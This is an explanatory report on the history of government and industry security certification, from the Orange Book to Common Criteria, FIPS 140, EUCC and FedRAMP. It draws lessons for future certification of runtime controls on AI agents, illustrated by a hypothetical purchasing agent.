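# What the history of security certification predicts for AI agent safety standards

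## What security certification is and what it would test in an AI agent

Security certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, organisation or service meets a published set of security requirements, called a standard. Governments have run certification schemes for computer products since the 1980s, and card networks and web browser makers later imposed their own on the firms that depend on them. Standards bodies and governments are now working out how to do something similar for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools. Much of that work concerns runtime controls, which limit, approve, record or stop an agent's actions while it is working.

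If suppliers begin to sell certified agents, will the certificate make those agents safer, and who will make suppliers care about earning it? People in computer security have dealt with both questions for about forty years.

AI buyers currently have little other evidence to rely on. Brundage et al. (2026) found that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading AI developers' safety and security claims are accurate, or whether the developers' practices meet the relevant standards. Consumer products, company accounts and food all get more rigorous scrutiny.

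### An agent that buys supplies

Take a company that lets an AI agent buy its office and workshop supplies. The agent reads requests from staff, compares catalogues, places orders and pays for them. The company has put five runtime controls around it:

- a spending limit of $20,000 a month;
- a list of permitted vendors, which the purchasing department maintains;
- human approval for any single order above $1,000;
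- a log of every request, order, refusal and approval;
- a stop mechanism, with which a manager can halt the agent at any moment.

A component outside the AI model, called a policy enforcement point, enforces the limit, the vendor list and the approval rule. It intercepts each order the agent tries to place before the order reaches the vendor, compares the amount and the vendor with the company's rules, then passes the order, refuses it or holds it until a person answers. Keeping this component separate from the model makes an assessor's job much easier. Nobody can yet inspect a language model and establish that it will always respect a $20,000 limit, but an assessor can send thousands of trial orders to a separate component and count the ones it wrongly lets through.

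For the vendor list, an assessor would check that orders to unlisted vendors fail and find out who can edit the list. For approvals, the assessor would check whether the approver sees the order exactly as it will be sent, and what happens to an order when nobody replies. The log would have to be complete, and the agent must not be able to alter it. The assessor would test the stop mechanism on half-finished orders, which are the difficult case.

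The agent could pass the tests for all five controls and still buy the wrong gloves from a permitted vendor, at $900 per order. A certificate for the controls would cover how much damage the agent can do in a month, but not its judgement, which is what worries many buyers.

The same model inside a different company, with a higher limit and no approval rule, would also pose a different risk. Amanda Craig Deckard, who directs public policy in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, said in the final episode of Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025) that the setting in which a customer deploys an AI system changes the risk. She also said that good practice for testing whole systems lags perhaps even further behind than practice for testing models. Runtime controls are part of the whole system, so a standard for them would depend on the less developed kind of testing.

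### From standard to certificate

Suppose a standard requires an agent to enforce a spending limit set by the customer. Before anyone can test this, someone has to decide how many trial orders to send, whether refunds and foreign currencies count, and how many failures are too many. Two assessors who decide these details differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same product. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, describes a division of labour in which bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set broad objectives and qualitative requirements, and benchmark organisations turn them into precise measurements.

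The supplier then proposes a scope, meaning the product version, functions, systems and threats the certificate will cover. For the purchasing agent, the scope might include the enforcement point and the log but leave out the payment service they connect to. It might or might not include hostile text on the web pages the agent reads. These boundaries are harder to draw for AI than for a product like a door lock. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a workshop report on what AI can learn from standards in other industries, lists the lack of universal definitions and the rapid growth in possible uses among the obstacles to setting AI standards.

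An assessor, which is a laboratory or auditor, then checks the product. Some schemes grade the depth of this examination and call the grade an assurance level. At a low level the assessor may only read the supplier's documents and run a few tests, while at a high level the work can include reviewing the source code and attempting attacks for months. A high assurance level means that the examination was thorough. It is easy to misread as a measure of the product's strength, but examining a modest control thoroughly does not make it stronger.

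Assessors also need accreditation, which is approval by a body that examines their competence and independence. Without it, an assessor can be trusted for its title rather than its skill. According to *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), President Trump's 2026 executive order on AI provides for "trusted partners" but sets no criteria for the title, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation deserves it. FAS recommends that the Department of Defense name qualified federally funded research centres as third-party assessors, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria.

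If the assessor is satisfied, the certification body issues the certificate, and oversight should continue after that. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, outlines a complete process for AI developers. A developer registers its model and submits a self-assessment, a third party audits it, a committee reviews the audit, and the certificate goes into a public registry. Continuous monitoring follows. A developer that falls short gets a corrective action plan. If it still falls short, it faces suspension or decertification, and the failure is made public.

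The later links, surveillance (repeat checks after the first assessment) and withdrawal of the certificate, matter more for an agent than for most products. An audit describes a system as it was on one date or over one past period. If the supplier of the purchasing agent replaces the underlying model in March, adds a new payment tool in April and changes the format of the approval screen in May, a certificate from February describes none of those changes. Surveillance is meant to catch them, but a supplier has little reason to fear the annual visit if it has never seen a certification body withdraw a certificate.

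### What exactly holds the certificate

The supplier of the purchasing agent could truthfully advertise itself as "certified" on the basis of quite different kinds of certificate. A product certificate covers a particular version of the agent or of its enforcement point, and is based on tests of that version. A management system certificate covers the supplier as an organisation. The best-known security example is ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard under which an assessor checks that a company identifies its security risks, assigns people to deal with them and reviews the results. A supplier can legitimately hold that certificate while its agent's spending limit contains a serious bug, because the assessor examined how the company manages security and did not test the limit.

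Certification of a service falls somewhere between the two. The assessor examines a running operation, which here means the hosted agent, its servers, its administrators and the way updates reach customers. Service certification probably comes closest to covering what buyers want to know about, since most will rent the agent rather than install it. It is also the hardest kind to keep current, because a hosted service can change at any time.

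Attestation is a weaker commitment, or at least a different one. The organisation itself, or an auditor giving an opinion, signs a statement that requirements are met. A cloud company's "SOC 2 report", for example, gives an auditor's opinion on controls that the company itself described, and customers have to read it to learn what the auditor examined and which exceptions the auditor found. With self-attestation, no outsider checks the claim. A contract or statute may still penalise a false statement, so the document's value depends heavily on who can enforce that penalty.

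### Who writes the standard and who gives it force

Standards come from three kinds of sponsor. Governments write them for their own purchasing or put them into law. Industries write them through consortia, or through one dominant firm that sets terms for everyone it deals with. Open communities, often made up of volunteers, publish requirements that anyone may use for free, but they usually cannot compel anyone to use them.

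The force of a standard is its power to change suppliers' behaviour because they lose something by ignoring it. They may lose a contract, face a fine or lawsuit, or pay a higher insurance premium. A gatekeeper, such as a browser maker or card network, may also shut them out of a market.

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set up those regimes believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards, so they used "carrots and sticks" to change how much security was worth to firms. The researchers used these cases and interviews to rate four possible approaches for developers of advanced AI.

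| Approach | Why developers would comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Legal penalties, suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Access to federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Harm to reputation from lacking a certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
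| Self-regulation with government help | Market forces | Low | Low | Low |

These are informed judgements about regimes that the researchers designed, and they concern how well developers protect their models and systems from theft, misuse and compromise, not how well an agent's controls work. The low mark for industry-led certification also depends on the assumption that only reputation is at stake. An industry sponsor has much more leverage if it controls access to something suppliers need, as a card network controls access to card payments.

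The same 2026 executive order provides for government review of certain powerful models before release, but participation is voluntary, so laboratories that cooperate now can later stop. Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls voluntary participation the order's main flaw because a voluntary regime cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound."

Suppliers sometimes want binding security rules, provided that their rivals have to follow them too. Ciaran Martin, who founded and ran Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in an episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025) that telecom companies asked the British government for legal rules around 2018. The government had been "asking us nicely to do expensive things", as Martin paraphrased them, and their boards kept asking whether competitors were doing the same. With a rule that applied to everyone, and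 that the industry had helped to write, the companies could answer yes. Martin was much less hopeful about small firms. British guidance once told businesses that were living week to week to build defences against hostile states, which they could never have afforded, and Martin knows of no country that has found a good answer since. A small company that rents a purchasing agent would be in the same position if a standard left it to configure and test the controls itself.

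Many regimes have more than one sponsor. In the European Union, legislators set the legal duties in the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and European standardisation bodies write the detailed technical standards. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that both laws use a "presumption of conformity", under which authorities presume that a product built to the relevant standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In the federal-use approach that Mitch and colleagues describe, the government sets the requirements and a third-party assessor audits periodically. It therefore helps to ask who wrote a regime's standard, who checks compliance and who can punish a failure, because these are often three different organisations.

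### "At best a partial success"

In December 2024 Microsoft began to gather outside experts on testing in eight fields, from civil aviation to pharmaceuticals, to see what AI could learn from them. Microsoft sells AI systems and so has an interest in how governments decide to test them, but its cybersecurity contributor, Baker, gives testing a mixed assessment. Baker's account in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* (2025) starts in the 1960s, when time-sharing first let several people use one computer at once and defence and intelligence agencies began to worry about ordinary users reading classified data. Many experts concluded that the solution was to set security standards and test systems against them. Baker writes that sixty years later this is still the closest thing to an answer anyone has, and that it is "at best a partial success".

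Baker connects the failures with "politics and policy writ large at the turn of the twenty-first century" and expects them to offer lessons about how AI standards will succeed and fail. Baker writes that early design choices carry the "DNA" of the historical moment that produced them. According to Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025), which introduces the eight studies, experts in all eight fields agreed that such choices are difficult to scale down or undo later. The American government's first product ratings, in the "Orange Book" of 1985, are an example, since they grew out of military needs. Schneier on Security's *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (2001) attributes the ratings' failure to spread through industry to costly testing, the small number of laboratories and a poor fit with civilian buyers' needs.

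Another difficulty is that nobody measures the results of security work very well. Martin called it a paradox that a field with so much data has so few metrics for what works. When a board asks how much harm a new security measure will prevent, and at what cost, its security chief usually cannot say. Certification has the same problem, because an assessor can establish that the purchasing agent has a log that meets the standard without knowing how many bad purchases the log prevents. Martin advised organisations to use standards and testing to get 80 or 90 per cent of the way, and then to protect whatever their managers know to be important, whether or not a standard requires it.

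The fields also differ in when they test. Drug regulators put most of their effort into trials before a product reaches the market. Craig Deckard reported that the follow-up studies they require do not always happen, partly because regulators have limited resources to enforce them. The software industry did less testing before release and came to rely on outside researchers who find flaws in products already on sale and report them to the maker, sometimes for a payment known as a bug bounty. Deckard wants both kinds of testing for AI but doubts that they will get equal emphasis, since money and staff are limited. For an agent whose supplier changes it every few weeks, testing after release looks like the better starting point, although researchers may report a flaw in a purchasing agent only after the agent has lost money.

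Martin does see an advantage in starting early. Engineers built the internet without security in mind and have been repairing it ever since, whereas people writing standards for newer technologies, including applied AI, can tell suppliers at the outset what requirements they must meet. But Baker's point about DNA suggests a drawback to starting early, because a requirement written in 2026 around a spending limit and an approval button could shape purchasing agents for decades, including agents that place orders too quickly for anyone to press the button.

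## Government security ratings for products, from the Orange Book to Common Criteria

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* traces the American ratings to military requests such as one from the Air Force's Military Airlift Command around 1970. The command mostly carried unclassified cargo and passengers, but it sometimes had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to handle those missions on its ordinary mainframes while people without security clearances were using the same machines. Lipner, who wrote the paper, worked on the Air Force's security research, reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's program for secure software development, so he knew the ratings from both the government's side and the vendors'.

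### The Ware and Anderson reports

The Defense Department had already asked a task force under Willis Ware, of the RAND Corporation, to study the problem. The task force reported in February 1970 that no technology of the time could protect classified data on a system open to uncleared users. It also expected ordinary commercial software to lack the necessary controls. The department classified the report, so few people outside the defence community read it.

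The Air Force still wanted its shared computers, and in 1972 it convened a second panel, which produced what became known as the Anderson Report, after the consultant James Anderson. The panel put the cost of doing without secure shared computers at $100 million a year and proposed a research program built around the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data and allows or refuses it. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, quotes the panel's requirements for this component, which come to three properties:

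- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every attempt, with no way around it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The panel reasoned that any program able to bypass the monitor becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and open to full analysis. If the monitor is too big to analyse, nobody can know whether it works. The policy enforcement point around the purchasing agent is essentially a reference monitor for orders instead of files, so an assessor would have to establish that it cannot be bypassed, is tamper-proof and is small enough to analyse.

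Schaefer, who was chief scientist of the centre that issued the Orange Book, describes how the size requirement weakened. By 1979 the field had adopted a vaguer term, "trusted computing base", for all the code that security depended on, which Schaefer saw as giving up the panel's demand for a simple mechanism. The Orange Book's drafters restated the requirement in 1982, asking for simplicity instead of small size because engineers had found that small pieces of code could still be hard to understand.

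Researchers after Anderson also developed formal models of access control. Under discretionary access control, users decide who may read their files. If Alice runs a program that someone has secretly altered, the program can read whatever Alice can read and copy it into a file that Bob can open, without breaking any rule. Mandatory access control prevents this. The system gives every user a clearance and every file a label such as Secret, then enforces rules that users cannot waive. A program that has read Secret data cannot write it into an unclassified file, whatever permissions Alice has granted.

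The researchers had good reason to care about design as well as testing. In the 1970s, "tiger teams" attacked operating systems with the owners' consent and almost always got in. Vendors patched the holes, but a new team usually broke in again within a couple of weeks, often through the patches. Even when a team failed, the system could still have flaws that the team hadn't had the time or imagination to find.

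### Seven classes

At first the Defense Department paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, an official there, changed the approach so that the government would publish criteria, manufacturers would build commercial products to meet them, and the government would rate the results. In 1981 the department set up a Computer Security Center inside the National Security Agency (NSA) to evaluate products for free and list the successful ones.

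The centre's advisers disagreed about how to organise the criteria. One proposal would have let developers pick requirements to suit a product's intended use. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, objected that purchasing officers know how to specify an order but cannot compare competing technical designs, so they needed a single scale of ratings. Schell won the argument, and the centre circulated its first draft in May 1982, expecting to publish the final version that October. But the draft drew enough comments to fill file drawers, and the final version, the Orange Book, came out in August 1983. It became a formal Defense Department standard in December 1985.

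| Class | What it added | Candidate named in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the product failed to reach a higher class | None |
| C1 | Logins and discretionary access control | Unix |
| C2 | Individual accountability and a log of security events | IBM's RACF, and rival add-ons for the same mainframes |
| B1 | Labels on data and mandatory access control | Honeywell's GCOS |
| B2 | Mandatory control of everything users can reach, and a structured design | Multics |
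| B3 | Separation of security code from other code, with evidence that it meets the reference monitor requirements | A redesign of Multics, cancelled in 1976 |
| A1 | A formally specified and verified design | Honeywell's SCOMP and two research systems |

The drafters expected a vendor to get its existing product rated C2, add labels to reach B1 (known inside the centre as mandatory control with "training wheels"), and then build something much stronger. They dropped the example systems before publication, and Lipner thinks this mattered because evaluators then had to interpret each class without a real product to compare against.

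### An evaluation, step by step

A vendor first submitted a product for a particular class. The centre then assigned a team of government and contract evaluators, most of whom had not helped write the criteria. Many were recent graduates, and vendors complained to Schaefer that the evaluators had less experience than the developers whose work they were judging.

The team then compared the product with the text, and disputes usually began at this stage. Class C2 required control over access to "named objects", such as files. It was unclear whether a channel that carried messages between two programs was a named object, or whether an operator inside the locked machine room had to log in like everyone else. Evaluators and vendors argued over such points in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything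 which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". The evaluators also asked the drafters what they had meant, but the drafters often disagreed with one another.

Unresolved questions went into a formal interpretation process, with rounds of proposals, comments and revisions. According to Schaefer, an answer took from weeks to years. Evaluators treated each answer as a precedent, and the answers nearly always added requirements, a pattern that became known as "criteria creep". A vendor waiting for an answer could not safely settle its design, because a wrong guess was expensive to reverse. Some vendors gave up because the hardware had become obsolete in the meantime.

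The evaluators also wanted more paperwork. For C2 and B1 the Orange Book required two manuals, test records and a brief account of the design, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on extensive design documents because they could not otherwise understand the systems well enough to judge them. Vendors' existing documents were often patchy or out of date, so the vendors hired people to write new ones for the evaluators, but these documents gave the developers little help.

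By the time the centre finally rated and listed a product, the vendor was often selling a version several releases newer. The centre later created a program for extending ratings to new releases, but during Schaefer's time there it could not agree on how to apply the program to products rated B2 or above.

The drafters had named RACF, the security add-on for IBM mainframes, as an example of C2, but in 1984 the centre rated it only C1. Lipner found no document explaining why, but he recalls discussion of "object reuse", the requirement that a new file contain nothing left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought the control would slow the system too much. Schaefer, who handed IBM the certificate, blames the security log, which IBM's customers wanted to be able to switch off for better performance. In both accounts, the problem was speed. A competing product, ACF2, earned C2 at about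 the same time, so the requirements were achievable. No other product ever received a C1 rating.

### "C2 by '92"

Lipner reports that by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or above. Three products had reached B1, and vendors had completed twelve evaluations at the lower C2 level, some of them for successive versions of one product.

The government responded with a 1987 policy that required agencies processing national security information to use systems rated C2, a low rating. The centre promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". Most vendors put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation, after which an agency would have had trouble buying a commercial one without the rating. Lipner's yearly table adds up to 32 evaluations at C2 between 1984 and 1998, 28 at B1 and 15 at B2 or above. The busiest year was 1994, with 17 evaluations.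 These totals overstate the number of different products, since vendors often submitted new versions of old ones.

The policy placed little burden on agencies, because they would probably have bought the rated product anyway. But a B2 or A1 system was usually a separate product with few buyers. In 1990, Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-class evaluation of a major vendor's product because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, then stopped selling it and gave it to a consulting company.

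Mandatory controls were also hard to use. On ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the Pentagon used during the Vietnam War, a new file took the highest classification of any file its author had opened in that session, and only people with rights to all of those files could open it. Users sometimes closed a file and could not reopen it. In a later Navy experiment with military email, researchers found a system built on a strict mandatory model almost unusable. Designers could exempt some programs from the rules, but the exemptions weakened the mathematical case for the model.

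Purchasing officers caused problems that Schell's simple ladder of ratings was meant to prevent. When Multics was the only B2 product on the list, one officer refused to let the Air Force require B2, calling this anticompetitive. Other agencies demanded A1 for closed systems where nearly every user already had the necessary clearance and B1 would have been enough. Schaefer could not even persuade most of his own centre's managers to use the products on its list.

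### Two insiders' verdicts

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's negatives appear to outweigh its positives. Government buyers were too small a part of the market to change how vendors built their products, and neither they nor commercial customers valued the changes the criteria demanded. He also thinks much of the research and engineering effort that went into mandatory controls, formal models and documents for evaluators was wasted.

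Schaefer, who helped write the criteria, still defends them. He thinks seven fixed classes were the right choice, and that slow, overcautious evaluation ended the vendors' interest. He accepts some of the blame, admitting that the drafters asked no purchasing officers to review the wording, treated the glossary as an afterthought and never wrote down which requirements mattered most. His role gives him a reason to look for the fault elsewhere, but his stories of abandoned products do show that delay reduced supply. They are less convincing as a full explanation, because Digital and IBM both got as far as building high-security systems and then could not find enough customers.

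The case for the Orange Book is strongest for its lower classes. Logins, individual permissions and security logs are now common in operating systems, and most major vendors had their systems evaluated for these features. Lipner grants that the case for success is stronger here, but considers it an open question whether vendors would have added the features anyway. The record is not enough to decide this, because other pressures were acting on the same companies at the same time. At a minimum, the C2 policy gave vendors a commercial reason to finish and document controls that buyers would accept.

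Lipner allows that his verdict could change depending on the long-term benefit of the international evaluation system that grew out of the Orange Book.

### From ITSEC to Common Criteria

The American centre evaluated only American vendors' products. Other countries set up their own schemes, and many agreed to follow the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria, or ITSEC. A vendor that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic therefore needed two evaluations. Governments began discussing a shared scheme in the early 1990s, and by the end of the decade they had agreed on the Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book and ITSEC. The recognition agreement SOG-IS (2010) still provided for the older European certificates.

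The Common Criteria lets a vendor choose its requirements from a catalogue, reviving an idea that Schell had defeated in 1982. One entry, for example, requires the log to connect each event with the user who caused it. The vendor begins with a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should resist and the security functions it offers. A protection profile is a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. A vendor can follow a profile or, in many schemes, write its own target from scratch.

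The vendor also chooses how thoroughly the laboratory will examine the product, from evaluation assurance level 1 (EAL1), the most basic and cheapest, to EAL7, the most rigorous. India's Common Criteria certification scheme warns buyers that a higher level does not necessarily mean better security.

Certificates are hard to compare because the vendor sets both the scope and the level. One supplier of a purchasing agent could write a security target that covers only the log and earn EAL4. A rival could write one that also covers the spending limit, vendor list, approvals and stop mechanism, and earn EAL2. A buyer who compared only the levels would choose the first agent, even though less of it had been checked.

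Protection profiles were supposed to solve this problem, but for years few vendors used them. Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier processed the security targets of nearly 1,900 products for *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* and found that, on average across product categories, only 14 per cent of certified products followed a profile. Hardware products followed profiles more often than software did. Even databases and operating systems that claimed to follow a profile differed considerably in the requirements they met.

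The delays of the 1980s also returned. An EAL4 evaluation could take one to two years, by which time the vendor had often released a new version. A certificate applied to one version in particular configurations, and any update to the evaluated part invalidated it. Vendors could join a maintenance program in which evaluators checked only the changes, but Kaluvuri and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of certified products were in it. Outside the program, a vendor technically lost its certificate if it fixed a security hole, but could keep advertising the certificate if it went on selling the flawed version.

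Vendors gained wider recognition for their certificates. Member countries originally accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4, according to *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions* by Corsec, a certification consultancy. They narrowed this in September 2014, and *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, BSI, gives the new limits as EAL2 or an internationally agreed "collaborative" protection profile. A vendor with an EAL4 certificate could no longer count on other members to accept the deeper part of the examination. Rolf (2025), in *US NIAP Overview*, lists sixteen member countries that issue certificates and seventeen, including Britain, that only accept them.

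### The American turn to narrow tests

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA runs, took over the American side of this work. In March 2014 it announced that broad evaluations of general-purpose operating systems, which had been the main purpose of the Orange Book, did not provide enough security benefit to justify their cost.

From the late 1990s, independent researchers kept finding flaws in certified products, which did no better under attack than uncertified ones. By 2005 some national schemes were questioning the process, and the Common Criteria members eventually concluded that examining design documents in detail brought no benefit. They moved towards short lists of security features, each with a specified test. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2015) follows this approach.

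A specified test leaves much less room for the arguments that had filled the evaluators' forum, but nobody has to examine what the list omits.

By 2024 the United States and much of Europe were using the Common Criteria in very different ways. *CC Statistics 2024*, by the Spanish testing laboratory jtsec, counts 382 certified products that year, down from 470 in 2023. About 85 per cent followed a profile, compared with the earlier 14 per cent. All 73 American certificates were for profiles with no assurance level. France, the Netherlands and Germany issued most of the certificates at EAL4 and above, and Europe's most popular profile was for secure chips. Rolf reports that network devices made up 48 per cent of evaluations in NIAP's count for the 2024 fiscal year, and operating systems 5 per cent.

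A policy known as CNSSP 11 requires federal agencies to choose from the American list when they buy commercial products for national security systems. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership’s Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) explains how a product gets on the list. The vendor picks one of nine laboratories, and together they choose a profile and the features to test. The laboratory runs the tests and searches public records for known vulnerabilities. NIAP then reviews the reports and lists the product.

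The inspectors examined this process after it had failed badly. Ivanti sold Connect Secure as a virtual private network, or VPN, which lets staff reach an office network through an encrypted connection. Ivanti had it tested as a general network device, so the laboratory never evaluated the VPN function that customers were buying. The laboratory searched for known flaws in early October 2023 and finished its report in mid-December. On January 10, 2024, Ivanti disclosed two serious vulnerabilities, and attackers were soon exploiting them. On January 19, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to act, and the NSA issued its own emergency directive ten days later.

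NIAP did notice, and the laboratory did limited retesting on February 6. Ivanti disclosed a fifth vulnerability on February 8. NIAP certified the product on February 23, and its officials told the inspectors that they had not known about the fifth vulnerability at the time. The inspectors alerted them in May 2024, but the product was still on the list in July 2025. NSA officials said that NIAP had no policy for removing it, although NIAP's manual provided for withdrawing certificates.

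Ivanti's choice of profile was unusual, since more than 97 per cent of the VPN products on the list had been tested against a VPN profile. But the rules allowed it, and the list did not clearly warn buyers about it. NIAP now requires vendors to select a profile that covers a product's core feature, and in July 2025 it gave itself clearer power to withdraw certificates. It also agreed to search for new flaws just before certification and to show on its website which features the laboratory had and had not tested. When the DoD Office of Inspector General checked whether NIAP had removed the Ivanti products, it found that two newer versions, which NIAP had certified that June, were still listed.

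NIAP is still revising what it tests. ICMC's *NIAP Update* (2026), a conference notice, describes work to move NIAP's profiles to the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria. Atsec, a testing company, reports that compliance with the NSA's approved set of cryptographic algorithms will be mandatory from 2027.

### Europe's single scheme

The European Union has kept the deeper examinations and moved them into one scheme, EUCC, based on the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. Certificates come at two levels, "substantial" and "high". The scheme launched on February 27, 2025, according to *Introducing EUCC* by Thales, which holds one of the first certificates. The French cybersecurity agency issued the first two certificates about six weeks later. The older national schemes in the EU have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*.

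Private certification bodies can also issue EUCC certificates. *Our First EUCC Certificate*, from atsec, which owns one of these bodies, describes a certificate awarded to a file-erasing program at the "substantial" level after an EAL2 evaluation. Such software is still the exception. *EU Cybersecurity Certificates*, the public register kept by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, held 99 certificates in August 2026, mostly for chips and smart cards. One likely reason is that a smart card does a few fixed things and changes little after sale, so the results of a long evaluation still apply to the product in use. A hosted purchasing agent is the opposite, although its policy enforcement point could be more like a smart card if the supplier kept it small and rarely changed it.

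EUCC is voluntary, so for now any pressure to certify has to come from customers or other laws. ENISA has invited companies to join pilot evaluations that connect EUCC with the Cyber Resilience Act. Viou (2026), in *EUCC*, writes that a proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act, published in January 2026, would speed up the adoption of certification schemes and let companies use certificates to simplify compliance with other rules. Viou works for Fortinet, a security vendor that has an obvious reason to welcome a single certificate that satisfies several regulators.

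## Security certificates that government suppliers must hold

Federal rules limit what American government agencies may buy, so their suppliers have less choice about certification than a European software company, which can ignore EUCC until a customer asks for it. "C2 by '92" set such a rule for operating systems, and three later schemes do the same for encryption, cloud services and defence contractors. The encryption and cloud schemes are still in force, but in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the most demanding part of the contractor scheme, four months before it was due to begin.

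| Scheme | What it covers | Who does the checking | What a supplier loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140 | Modules that encrypt or sign data | An accredited laboratory, then NIST | Sales to agencies that need encryption |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services | An accredited assessor, then government reviewers | Federal agencies as customers |
| CMMC | Defence contractors' own computer systems | Since the suspension, mostly the contractor itself | Eligibility for the contract |

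### FIPS 140 and its queue

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs it and manages the keys. Federal Information Processing Standard 140, or FIPS 140, sets requirements for these modules at four security levels. The obligation falls on the buyer, because an agency that has to encrypt data must use a validated module. NIST treats data encrypted by any other module as unprotected.

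To get a module validated, the vendor hires an accredited laboratory and gives it the module and its documents. The laboratory works through the derived test requirements (NIST, 2016), which turn the standard's clauses into specific checks. The module's algorithms and its source of random numbers need separate certificates. The laboratory then sends its report to NIST, where it waits for review. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the laboratory must pay a fee before the report can leave "pending review", and the report then gets a reviewer as resources become available.

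ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, a note written before the rules changed in September 2026, estimates that the whole certification process takes 18 to 30 months and costs more than $200,000. At the time, suppliers waited close to two years for NIST to begin its review.

The queue grew with the move to FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard. NIST began reviewing modules against it in 2022, and only 19 had finished by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST offered provisional validation to modules that laboratories had submitted before 2024. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, judged that provisional validation had not shortened the process much. Lawlor counted 236 modules on NIST's list in September 2025, about 15 staff across the program, and seven validations in August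 and September combined. At that pace, clearing the list would take more than five years.

NIST planned quicker reviews for simple software modules and aimed for a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and no queue by mid-2026. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports significant progress on the backlog, but the SafeLogic module it announces joined the queue on May 19, 2026, so the queue still existed then. Another 231 modules were in laboratories at the start of that month, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026).

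### A repaired module without a certificate

A FIPS 140 certificate lists a specific version of the software or firmware. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* tells buyers to check that this is the exact version they have installed, because a certificate for the same product family is not enough.

Suppose a federal agency rents the purchasing agent, and the agent's log relies on version 2.0 of an encryption module. A researcher finds a serious flaw in version 2.0, and a week later the module's vendor releases version 2.1 to fix it. The agency can keep version 2.0, which is certified but has a known flaw, or install version 2.1, which is safer but counts as no encryption under NIST's rule until it is validated. NIST accepts smaller submissions for some changes to a validated module, including fixes for known vulnerabilities, but a laboratory still has to prepare the submission and NIST still has to approve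 it, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime if the agency keeps using version 2.0.

Patching a product also left it without a valid Common Criteria certificate, as the last section explained, but this mostly meant that the vendor could no longer advertise the product as certified. Under FIPS 140, an agency that installs the patch breaks a federal rule. An out-of-date certificate can do more harm when the standard is more binding.

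The problem also affects vendors that update on a regular schedule. Geomys, which maintains the cryptographic module for the Go programming language, shipped version 1.26.0 while an earlier version was still in review at NIST. The new version had passed its algorithm and functional tests and added several newer kinds of encryption. Geomys could not submit the final report because it was waiting for the certificate for the random number source. Developers could select the new version, but it had not been validated.

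The end of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, made matters worse for a while. Lawlor noted in October 2025 that laboratories could no longer submit revalidations under it. After that, a vendor that found a flaw in an older module could get the repaired version approved only under FIPS 140-3. On September 21, 2026, NIST moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its "historical" list. The modules themselves keep running, as Allison points out in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, and agencies can keep them in existing systems. But the certificates no longer support new federal purchases, as Gervis (2025) had warned vendors a year earlier in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*.

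As a longer-term response, NIST has been working with laboratories and vendors on an automated system for validating modules with less manual review, and atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* reports that a demonstration server is already running.

Despite these delays, FIPS 140 still matters, while the higher classes of the Orange Book do not. One likely reason is that a module is a small component that many products can share. A software company that can't wait two years in the queue can buy a validated module from a specialist such as SafeLogic and build it into its own product, which wasn't possible with a B2 operating system.

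### FedRAMP and automated evidence

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) vets cloud services. Congress put it into law in 2022, and the White House budget office set its current policy in a 2024 memorandum, M-24-15. FedRAMP (2025) describes its role under the law and the memorandum as providing one assessment and authorisation process for the whole government. Agencies can generally put their data only in cloud services that have gone through this process.

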